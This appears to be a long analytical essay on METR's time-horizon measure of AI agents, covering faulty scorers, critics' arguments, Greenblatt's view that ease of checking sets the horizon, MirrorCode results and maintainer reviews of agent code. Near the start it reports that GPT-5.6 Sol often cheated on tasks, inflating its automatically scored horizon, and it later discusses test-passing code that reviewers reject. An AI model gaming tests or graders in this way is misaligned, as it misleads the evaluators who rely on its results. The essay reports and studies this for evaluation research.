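The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, more than the factor of 10 that Kwa and colleagues allowed for. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap corresponds to more than 16 months of progress. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

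Each method has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, which the run doesn't show. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. This is why the upper end of that interval is more than 11,000 hours.

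Cheating also weakens the argument that errors cancel out of the trend. If every model cheated at the same rate, all scores would be too high by a similar amount. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than its predecessors, and METR believes the rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions.

Automatic scorers can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding issues that METR used to cross-check its trend, scores an agent's code by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the full set of 500, though OpenAI did not audit the rest. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found the same flaw in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of coding issues.

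Such tests lower the scores of strong models in particular. A weak model fails most problems anyway, so a few unfair tests hardly affect its result. A strong model might solve nearly all the problems, and then unfair tests cause most of its remaining failures. Its measured horizon is then too short, and progress among the best models looks slower than it is. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, against 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They made the SWE-bench Verified estimate before the audits, and faulty tests may have affected it. Nobody has published a comparable audit of METR's own suite, so the 16% can't be applied to HCAST with confidence.

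METR has people review runs suspected of cheating, so its scoring is no longer fully automatic. METR's scorers alone would give GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of over 270 hours, but the reviewers' decisions reduce it to 11.3 hours. An outsider can reproduce the published figure only by accepting those decisions or reading the runs too.

The reviewers have an easier question than a maintainer deciding whether to merge a code change, because they ask only whether the agent broke the rules. They also read far fewer runs than full grading would require, which keeps most of the cost advantage. But it isn't always clear whether a shortcut breaks the rules, because the task's author may not have thought to forbid it. Reviewers also can't correct for cheating that nobody flags.

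This review mainly removes passes that the agent didn't earn. METR also describes checking whether the agent had enough tokens to finish, but it doesn't describe a routine search for good work that a scorer rejected. Timing skilled people on a task can help catch a faulty scorer, since they may do the work properly and still fail. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, so most of the tasks that matter most to the strongest models' horizons lack this check.

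## The case that scorable tasks overstate what agents can do

Faulty scorers can make an agent look weaker than it is, but most critics of the time horizon think the larger error runs the other way. Their argument has three premises:

1. The tasks a program can score are not a random sample of the work people do.
2. The features that make a task scorable, such as a clear goal, a fixed output format and self-contained instructions, also make it easier for agents.
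3. People nevertheless use the horizon to judge how much of a real job agents can do.

They conclude that people expect agents to take over more work, and longer pieces of it, than agents really could.

METR accepts the first premise. It says on its results page that its tasks are much cleaner than economically valuable labor, and it gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon couldn't automate every job. METR compares the agent with newcomers, its tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and most jobs don't consist of well-specified, algorithmic tasks.

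There is decent evidence for the third premise too. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or ending. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph". Neither account shows how many readers take a horizon of several hours to mean several hours of their own job.

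The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is harder to establish than it looks. Clear instructions help people too, so critics have to show that vagueness hurts agents more than it hurts people. Suppose a vague request for a software fix takes a contractor four hours, and a precise version takes one. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete a typical one-hour task about 77% of the time and a four-hour task 50% of the time. If it completes the precise version 77% of the time and the vague version 50%, clear instructions helped it as much as they helped the contractor, and METR would get the same horizon from either version. If it completes the vague version only 20% of the time, its horizon on vague work is about 50 minutes, and the precise version overstates what it can do.

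*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by tuesdaybornwhale, gives one reason to expect scorable tasks to overstate what agents can do. METR chose tasks that need little context and that an agent can solve by typing commands, then put people in the same bare environment. People probably have an advantage over language models when they can draw on what they know about a project, and METR's setup removes that advantage. tuesdaybornwhale accepts the idea of a time horizon but calls for tasks with as much context as ordinary software jobs, and for timing people who already know that context.

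The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said in November 2026, according to a paraphrase in Newsroom America, that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding needs much more work. His comments support the second premise, but he did not estimate how much scorable tasks lengthen the horizon.

Critics use these premises to argue that the horizon is uninformative, that its level is too high, and that its growth is too fast. Each claim needs different evidence.

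### The claim that the horizon is uninformative

Witkin makes the most sweeping claim. When a reader of Transformer, which published his essay, objected that the graph clearly contains some signal, he replied that "the proper update is zero," meaning that nobody should change their expectations about AI because of the graph. He made an exception only for people who still doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all.

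To support this claim, Witkin would have to show that models with longer horizons aren't better at anything outside the suite, or that measurement errors are large enough to hide the differences between models. An unrepresentative suite isn't enough, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight.

Witkin points out that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorized in training. Of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in TH1, he could identify 35. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. He also objects that METR had only about three successful human attempts per HCAST task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more, although it also paid bonuses for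 speed.

None of these problems comes from automatic scoring, and a hand-graded suite could have all of them. They also seem too small to hide the trend. Measured horizons rose about 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3, while plausible errors in the human times would change a single horizon by a factor of 2.3. Memorized solutions could matter more, because newer models may have memorized more of them. But the HCAST contributor who kept only the tasks that outsiders had not seen eventually estimated that models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2030, within the range that Kwa and colleagues gave.

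The reader also pointed to METR's follow-up work, which found similar exponential trends in other fields. Witkin replied that the benchmarks in that study share METR's faults. Many rely on guesses about human times, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI developers tune their models for all of them. This is a good objection, because benchmarks with the same bias would agree whether or not the bias was large. But it does not show that the trend is noise, since random errors would make the benchmarks disagree.

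*How to game the METR plot* gives two more reasons for distrust. In 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. The post also suggests that the horizon might add little to a plain accuracy score, which would make it redundant but still informative. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models from the research institute Epoch AI, correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The horizon wouldn't track another measure so closely if it were mostly noise.

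### The claim that the level is too high

A much more common claim is that agents would have shorter horizons on real work. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks why people still write their own emails if agents can do hour-long tasks. His three main reasons are that the horizon covers only some kinds of work, that it allows too many failures, and that the tasks need little context.

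Ho notes that remote work makes up roughly 35% of tasks in the US economy by some measures, and software work a smaller share. In spring 2025, the best model's horizon was an hour at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99%, where the odds of success are about 100 times those at 50%, would leave a horizon of less than a minute.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also objects to the 50% standard. After METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, he wrote that this didn't mean the model could do most things people can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

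METR agrees with much of this. In a list of limitations published nine months after the original study, one of its main authors writes for METR that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when failures are damaging and hard to notice. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of length and almost no scoring errors. If scorers wrongly failed 2% of good work, even a perfect agent would fall short of 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

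Ho's third reason is that people have knowledge about their own jobs that an agent usually lacks. To answer an email about a project, he needs to remember earlier conversations with the sender and know what he wants from the project. But a contractor hired that morning would lack this knowledge too, so the email example shows that a newcomer's task is a poor model of most jobs, not that METR's horizon is too long for the newcomers it describes. Splitting a job into small tasks doesn't solve this problem. If it did, Ho points out, an agent that could do every one-second task could do the whole economy's work, which is absurd because each piece would depend heavily on the others.

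These are good reasons not to apply the horizon to jobs in general, but they would still hold if METR replaced every automatic scorer with an expert. Lee's objection is more closely related to scoring. He says that benchmarks use tasks that are easy to verify, while at work people may disagree about whether someone did a task well. To show that this makes the horizon too long, researchers would need to run the same agents on scorable and unscorable work, time people on both, and find that the agents do worse on the unscorable work than the human times predict.

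Witkin uses METR's messiness scores in place of this comparison. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features of real work and split them into a messier and a tidier half. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But a success rate is hard to interpret without the length of the tasks, since a model with a one-hour horizon will fail most eight-hour tasks however tidy they are. The tasks in both halves also had to be automatically scorable to enter the suite, so the split can't show how agents do on work that no program can score. The results also cover only models available by March 2025.

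METR's finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result is more direct evidence, as is Naam's calculation from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of 9 to 16 minutes. METR also concedes in its list of limitations that some overstatement is hard to avoid. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so a suite would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid any overstatement of real performance.

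### The claim that the growth is too fast

Naam points out that overstating agents' abilities by a constant factor would only make forecasts too early by a fixed number of doublings, about seven even for a hundredfold error. His case against the forecasts therefore depends on his further claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

Critics disagree about how far to trust the growth trend. Ho tells readers to put more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Lee suggests that the abilities researchers can measure may increasingly diverge from the ones people care about, as models take on tasks that last weeks or months. He had no measurements of such a divergence when he wrote this in April 2026. He did show that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could have been a statistical artifact, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus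 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

None of the three premises implies that the measured growth is too fast, because a suite can favor agents by the same factor every year. Critics need a fourth premise, that scorable tasks favor newer agents more than older ones. This might be true because longer tasks involve more choices that a scorer can't judge, or because developers train on work that a program can check.

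METR's way of choosing tasks might also contribute. In its list of limitations, METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If its staff are good at picking those, models will improve faster on the suite than on equally long tasks that nobody expected them to solve soon. METR mentions possible selection bias but not its direction or size.

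A commenter on Ho's essay expected slower progress on benchmarks that track economic output more closely. In their discussion, Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates". He also said that his early comparison of different fields showed significant variation in the rate of growth as well as the level, which makes a constant factor less certain. To settle this, researchers would have to compare scorable and unscorable work across several generations of models, because a single comparison can't show whether the gap is changing.

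Errors in how long humans are assumed to need for long tasks could also distort the growth rate. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR has misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. As with many of the suite's flaws, nobody knows the direction of the error.

### Which way the errors point

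An unrepresentative suite can overstate or understate what agents can do, and Ho gives an example of each. Chess is easy to score, and a suite of chess problems would have given programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a computer's graphical interface, is also scored automatically, but the best AI systems of spring 2025 completed little more than 40% of its tasks. People complete about 73%, taking a median of 112 seconds. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for its software tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly.

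*METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a parody, applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel. On 23 tasks chosen by the author, Excel has an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours, more than double that of Claude Mythos Preview, and a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. Whoever chooses the tasks can therefore choose the level of the horizon. Excel's 50% horizon is more than 300 times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for real models, so human time hardly predicts whether Excel succeeds on these tasks. Human time predicts agents' success on METR's suite much better, which makes the parody a better argument against trusting the level than against the whole method.

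Some of METR's choices make the horizon too short. The clearest example is leaving out failed human attempts. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, and the others give up after three and six hours. METR would record the task as two hours long, although two of the three people would have needed more than three hours. The task is harder than its recorded length suggests, so an agent's success on it adds too little to the agent's estimated horizon.

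METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant. Ho's summary of an appendix to the original study lists missing expertise, boredom, interruptions and a pay scheme that encouraged people to give up early. About half of the attempts at hour-long tasks failed, compared with almost none at four-second tasks, so the omission affects long tasks most. Survival analysis, a statistical method, can use a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. METR acknowledges that this would increase its estimates of task length. But the method normally assumes that people who quit would have needed about as long as those who carried on, and someone who lacks the expertise might never finish. Whether to count that person depends on whether the horizon should measure expertise, which METR would prefer to exclude.

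The direction and size of the known errors vary:

| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Size | Due to automatic scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR times newcomers | Too long for people who know the project | 5 to 18 times on a few of METR's own code changes | No |
| METR leaves out failed human attempts | Too short | 28 to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler | No |
| METR uses the geometric mean of human times | Too short as a measure of the labor an agent replaces | About 25% | No |
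| Models may have memorized public solutions | Too long | Unknown | No |
| Scorers reject good work | Too short | Unknown for METR's suite | Yes |
| Scorable tasks may suit agents better than people | Too long | Disputed | Yes |

METR defines the horizon by what a newcomer could do, so the first row is an error only for readers who apply the figure to experienced staff. Only two errors in the other rows have known sizes, and both make the horizon too short. If they multiply, correcting both would raise it by a factor of at most about 1.8 (1.47 × 1.25). If we ignore the errors of unknown size, the critics are right about newcomers' work only if scorable tasks inflate the horizon by more than that. A tenfold inflation would outweigh both corrections together, but a 50% inflation would outweigh either one alone and not both together.

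## The view that checkability itself sets the horizon

Supporters and critics of scorable tasks mostly argue about how far METR's figure lies from an agent's true horizon. On a third view, there is no single true horizon, because an agent can handle much longer tasks when the work is easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest case for this in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He had expected horizons on easy-to-check tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now thought 20 times was closer and well over 100 times was plausible.

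### Who can check the work

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers, which tasks from METR's own collections can illustrate.

| Tier | Example | Does a program score it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can cheaply check its own work | Finding a collision in a modified MD5 | Yes |
| The evaluator can check the work, but the agent can't easily do so | Looking up facts that the scorer compares with a hidden answer key | Yes |
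| The work is hard for anyone to check | Designing an evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful | No |

The automatic-scoring requirement separates the bottom row from the other two. Greenblatt thinks the larger gap in agents' performance is between the top two rows, which separate work agents can check themselves from work only the evaluator can check. If he is right, the share of self-checkable tasks in a suite affects its horizon more than the exclusion of tasks that need human judges. But he offers this as an impression and gives no measurements for the three tiers.

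He also treats the need for new ideas as a separate limit from checkability. An agent can build a lot of ordinary software by adding and fixing one piece at a time, but it can't find a clever algorithm that way. Some systems, such as software that runs on many machines at once, are also hard to build in small steps. His longest estimates therefore cover only software work that the agent can check itself and that needs no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

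### Training on checkable rewards

Greenblatt gives two reasons why agents do well on checkable work. The simpler one is that developers can train for it. A reliable score that is easy to compute gives them a reward for reinforcement learning and lets them see which training methods produce better models. Where they have no such score, he thinks models depend more on pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

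This training works on any scorable task, so it helps explain why agents do better on scorable work than on judgment-heavy work, but not why self-checkable tasks would be so much easier than other scorable tasks.

### Correcting mistakes during the work

Greenblatt's other reason applies only to self-checkable tasks. The agent writes tests, builds something, runs the tests, fixes what failed and starts again. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Several agents can write tests independently, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't spoil all of them. The method works when tests are easy to write and run, when a failed test shows what needs fixing, and when small repairs add up to a finished product.

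A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could produce very long horizons. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its working hours, measured in human time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is 0.95 to the power of *t*, which falls to 50% at about 13.5 hours. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.5% of hours contain a fatal one, and the 50% horizon rises to about 138 hours. If it catches 99%, the horizon is nearly 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, and if it catches every mistake, the horizon has no limit.

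In this model, the horizon doubles whenever the share of missed mistakes halves, as when agents go from catching 90% to 95%, or from 95% to 97.5%. Greenblatt believes that agents have reached the stage where each doubling on this kind of work is easier than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. The model alone doesn't imply this, because if halving the missed mistakes always took developers the same number of months, the horizon would grow exponentially, as on METR's chart. For his claim to hold, agents must come close to catching every mistake within a limited time.

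An early sign that feedback helps agents came in April 2025, when METR found impressive results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the RE-Bench tasks that give the agent its true score as it works. But METR singled out those tasks for one model and did not run them with the feedback removed.

### Greenblatt's estimates and trials

As of March 1, 2026, Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models between a month and several years on software work that they can check themselves and that needs few new ideas. He assumed that the agents could spend about as much as a person would cost. On tasks chosen at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thought the horizon was two to three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly.

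He based the long estimate partly on his own trials, for which he wrote software to coordinate the agents. He gave them two software projects that he thought would each take one person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two on instructions about what to measure and which tools to use, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up their code. He judged that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One project came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The other was shaping up to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. The code in both was poor.

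Three to twelve months of progress on a project that would take 3 to 30 years is between about 1% and a third of the work. METR's scorers require a finished result, so they would probably have marked both projects as failures. The trials are better evidence that agents can keep doing useful work for a long time than that they can complete year-long tasks. Greenblatt also judged the work himself, timed nobody, and kept the projects secret, so outsiders can't check his figures.

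A third trial gave a much shorter figure. The agents had to improve on an AI research result that was already well optimized, and they could easily check whether they had succeeded. They made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly through small adjustments, and were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Ease of checking therefore wasn't enough to give them a horizon of months.

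Greenblatt considered whether his coordinating software explained the difference from METR's results. He thought better software of this kind might help moderately on METR's suite, but that agents failed the remaining tasks there mainly because they lacked the ability.

For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult tasks of the favored kind, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. In METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, which is realistic for its suite, a 90% horizon is about 13 times shorter than a 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon were two working years (4,000 hours) and the 90% horizon eight hours, the ratio would be 500, and the slope would have to be about 0.25. How long a task takes people would then be a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. Greenblatt explains the gap by saying that success depends mostly on which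 task the agent gets, because some tasks contain an obstacle it can't pass and others don't.

### MirrorCode

Greenblatt also relied on results that METR and Epoch AI were about to publish. Rein (2026) announced them in April, in *MirrorCode*, as evidence that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch.

In each task, an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation, some example tests, and a tool that scores its code against those tests any number of times. It has no internet access. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and programming-language interpreters.

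Each target has hundreds or thousands of test cases, and the agent's program must exactly match the original's output on every one. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass with a table of expected answers. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so the agent can't pass by calling it. When Epoch instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded. In METR's suite, by contrast, cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon almost impossible to state.

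An agent can hardly have better conditions for checking itself. Whenever it is unsure what the program should do, it can run the original.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $4,000 to $34,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. However, nobody timed a person on the task, and the upper estimate is more than eight times the lower one. Strictly speaking, the agent also failed, since the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing an unusual case in a command for editing dates.

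Epoch released the full benchmark in June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Epoch estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All the models it tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild a large one, even though one attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

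An attempt must pass every test, which makes large programs especially hard. If an agent gets each behavior right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes a program with 1,000 tests about 37% of the time and one with 2,000 tests about 14% of the time. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so many agents produced most of a working program. A person might also miss a rare case, but without human attempts under the same rule, the scores can't be converted into a time horizon.

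The targets are open-source programs, so models may also have seen and memorized their code in training. Agents rebuilt some programs that Epoch's screening suggested they had not memorized, and failed on others that they apparently had. Epoch concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but may have contributed. Developers may also train models directly on this kind of task. *ProgramGym* (2026), published in October, offers environments for training agents to reproduce programs. If developers use them, later MirrorCode scores could rise faster than agents' ability on other long projects.

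### What later results say about the forecast

MirrorCode supports the claim that agents can do some self-checkable work that would take a person weeks, but it does not yet support a horizon of years. Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the hardest targets would take a person weeks to months, and no model had solved a large one by June. Stronger models have come out since, so that result doesn't refute a forecast for December.

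METR's November update is a less direct test. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week. If Greenblatt's factor of 20 still held, their horizon on self-checkable software work would be about 800 hours, or five months. A horizon of two years would require a factor of 100. Greenblatt's forecast therefore requires the factor to keep growing, as his argument about faster-than-exponential growth implies, or to have been larger than 20 from the start.

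His estimate for ordinary company work looks too optimistic. TechRadar reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without help in October. That suggests a gap of ten times or more from METR's figure, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI presumably estimates how long tasks take its own staff, while METR times newcomers.

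### A test within METR's own suite

If self-checking matters this much, its effect should be visible in METR's existing tasks, because agents can check their progress on only some of them. To look for the effect, one researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each HCAST and RE-Bench task and rate it on about 25 features, such as whether the agent can easily find out its exact score, whether it can improve that score in small steps, and whether the task needs new ideas. The researcher then compared the success rates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex with the rates that the horizon curve predicts for tasks of the same length.

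The analysis found no clear link. The researcher had named three features in advance as the most promising, including one that closely matched Greenblatt's favored category but wasn't restricted to software. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what was expected. In a wider set, the only feature with a statistically significant link to success was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That link was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

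An effect as large as Greenblatt estimates should have been easy to detect. With a slope of 0.6, a horizon 20 times longer raises the chance of success on a task from 50% to about 93%. But these models pass nearly all the short tasks, so no feature can make much difference there, and the suite has few long tasks. Errors in the human times or in GPT-5.4's ratings could also hide a real effect. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the difference is larger outside METR's suite. Greenblatt's largest estimates are for projects that take months or years, and METR's suite had no tasks close to that length.

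### Easy checking or easy division

A reply to Greenblatt accepted that agents can do these huge projects, but argued that this is because the projects are easy to divide. It suggested measuring a task by the shortest time *T* for which a large supply of people, each working on it for only *T* hours, could finish it. In a MirrorCode task, a newcomer can pick one failing test, run the original program to see the correct behavior, write the missing piece, check that nothing else broke, and leave. The reply guessed that people who each stayed a few days could finish such a project, so the agents' horizon might be a few days or a week. It also predicted that such a team would write messy code with many mistakes wherever the tests didn't reach, which is roughly how agents fail.

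A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter made a similar objection to MirrorCode, describing the target programs as collections of standard functions with little overall design. METR's rule that a task must be one coherent piece of work would exclude a list of separate problems. Rebuilding a program is more connected than that, but the more it resembles a list of separate repairs, the less we can infer about an agent's ability to manage a long project from the fact that a human would need several months.

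Greenblatt largely accepted the point. He thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days on this definition, with total labor capped at about 100 times what the task normally needs. But he argued that a short horizon of this kind can still matter a great deal. An agent that could do anything a relay of people could do in one-week shifts might speed up AI research considerably, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would be much less important. Agents may also be better than people at taking over a project from written notes.

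The two explanations overlap, because tests allow a newcomer to change an unfamiliar program safely. To separate them, researchers would need tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide. Greenblatt's AI research trial was probably one such task, and the agents made at most about a week of progress on it. One trial can't settle the question, but it fits the reply better than it fits a theory based on checking alone.

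### What METR's figure would then mean

Greenblatt thinks METR's suite understates what agents can do on some work and overstates it on other work, so his estimates give one model several horizons. The table applies them to METR's estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and to the 40-hour level at which Rein said METR would become much more concerned.

| Kind of work | Ratio to METR's horizon | If METR's horizon is 14.5 hours | If METR's horizon is 40 hours |
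|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checkable software work with few new ideas | about 20 times longer | 290 hours | 800 hours |
| METR's suite | 1 | 14.5 hours | 40 hours |
| Randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 5 to 7 hours | 13 to 20 hours |

The longest and shortest horizons for the same model differ by a factor of 40 to 60. No single correction to METR's figure could remove both errors, and a suite with more tasks like MirrorCode's would produce a longer horizon even if the models had not improved.

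The AI research that METR worries about includes both self-checkable work and work that is harder to check. Greenblatt's examples of self-checkable work are building internal tools, writing faster code for a precisely described experiment, and some experiments with prompts. Most machine-learning research is not self-checkable, because checking a result takes expensive computation or because someone has to judge which experiment is worth running. He therefore expects very long horizons on self-checkable work to speed up research only moderately before something else becomes the bottleneck. Even so, progress on such work was one reason he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

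By his figures, developers could give agents weeks of precisely specified engineering work well before METR's horizon reached 40 hours. Agents with a 40-hour horizon would still complete only about a third of the week-long tasks in a company's ordinary work.

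## How much work that passes the tests people would accept

Greenblatt and METR's critics agree that the horizon overstates what agents can do on ordinary software work. How much it overstates this depends partly on false passes, meaning work that passes automatic scoring but that a competent reviewer would reject. Researchers can count false passes by testing an agent's code and then asking someone who knows the project whether they would merge it. METR has had people review agents' code in three studies, the earliest covering five issues and the latest 95.

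### Five issues from METR's own code

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made 107 attempts at the five issues that METR's maintainers graded by hand in the original study. Kwa and colleagues split one issue in two because it described two separate pieces of work, which made six tasks. A score of 0.75 or 1 meant that the maintainers could merge the code.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
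|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | no attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | no attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers. It required short comments in ten Python files, and no agent completed it in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues noticed that contractors often didn't know the tools the code used, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

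These issues had no tests, so the experiment can't show how often a reviewer would reject changes that pass tests. It does let us check whether o1's results on work judged by people fit its 39-minute horizon from METR's suite. Given the contractors' times on the four tasks they attempted, a curve with that horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling predicts that o1 would succeed about 33% of the time. Its average score on those tasks was 0.43. Human review therefore gave no sign that the horizon was too long for newcomers' work, although four tasks can't rule out a large error in either direction.

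### Eighteen issues from two open-source projects

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compared tests with human review directly. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The people who originally resolved them took between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, 1.3 hours on average, and also wrote tests. METR gave the issues to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the tests, and ran the tests on its code.

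The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then picked one run per issue at random and had time to review 15 of them by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was good enough to merge without further work.

The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, and one run could have several.

| Kind of failure | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
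|---|---|---|
| The core function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Failures outside the core function, which the tests were meant to check, were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that didn't. Missing tests were the most common fault among the passing runs, but a more lenient rule about tests wouldn't have made any of them acceptable, because all 15 runs had at least three of the five failures.

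One stdlib-js issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji or accented letters. The agent's version passed all 26 test cases, and METR judged that it did exactly what the human version did. But the agent's version was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and reimplemented something the project already had a function for. Its tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

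Another issue had no settled right answer. The agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every element of a list. Its version returned the list afterwards, while the human version returned nothing. Both passed because the instructions didn't specify what to return and the tests didn't check it.

METR estimated that the four passing changes needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. By that estimate, a false pass still saved a person most of the work. The estimates are rough, because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without asking the original developers.

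Four passing changes is also a very small sample. Even if reviewers would accept half of all passing changes, they would reject all four one time in 16. The two projects have unusually high standards for documentation and tests, and many software teams would accept rougher code. METR used one model and a basic agent, and the issues it chose already had good tests and may have been described more clearly than most.

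### What maintainers accepted on 95 issues

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* attributes to Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They used the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and recruited four active maintainers of projects in it. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one maintains Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

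Epoch AI had already run five models on the benchmark: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to look for false fails, meaning good work that the tests reject. The changes were much smaller than those in the August study. Human solutions to these issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August.

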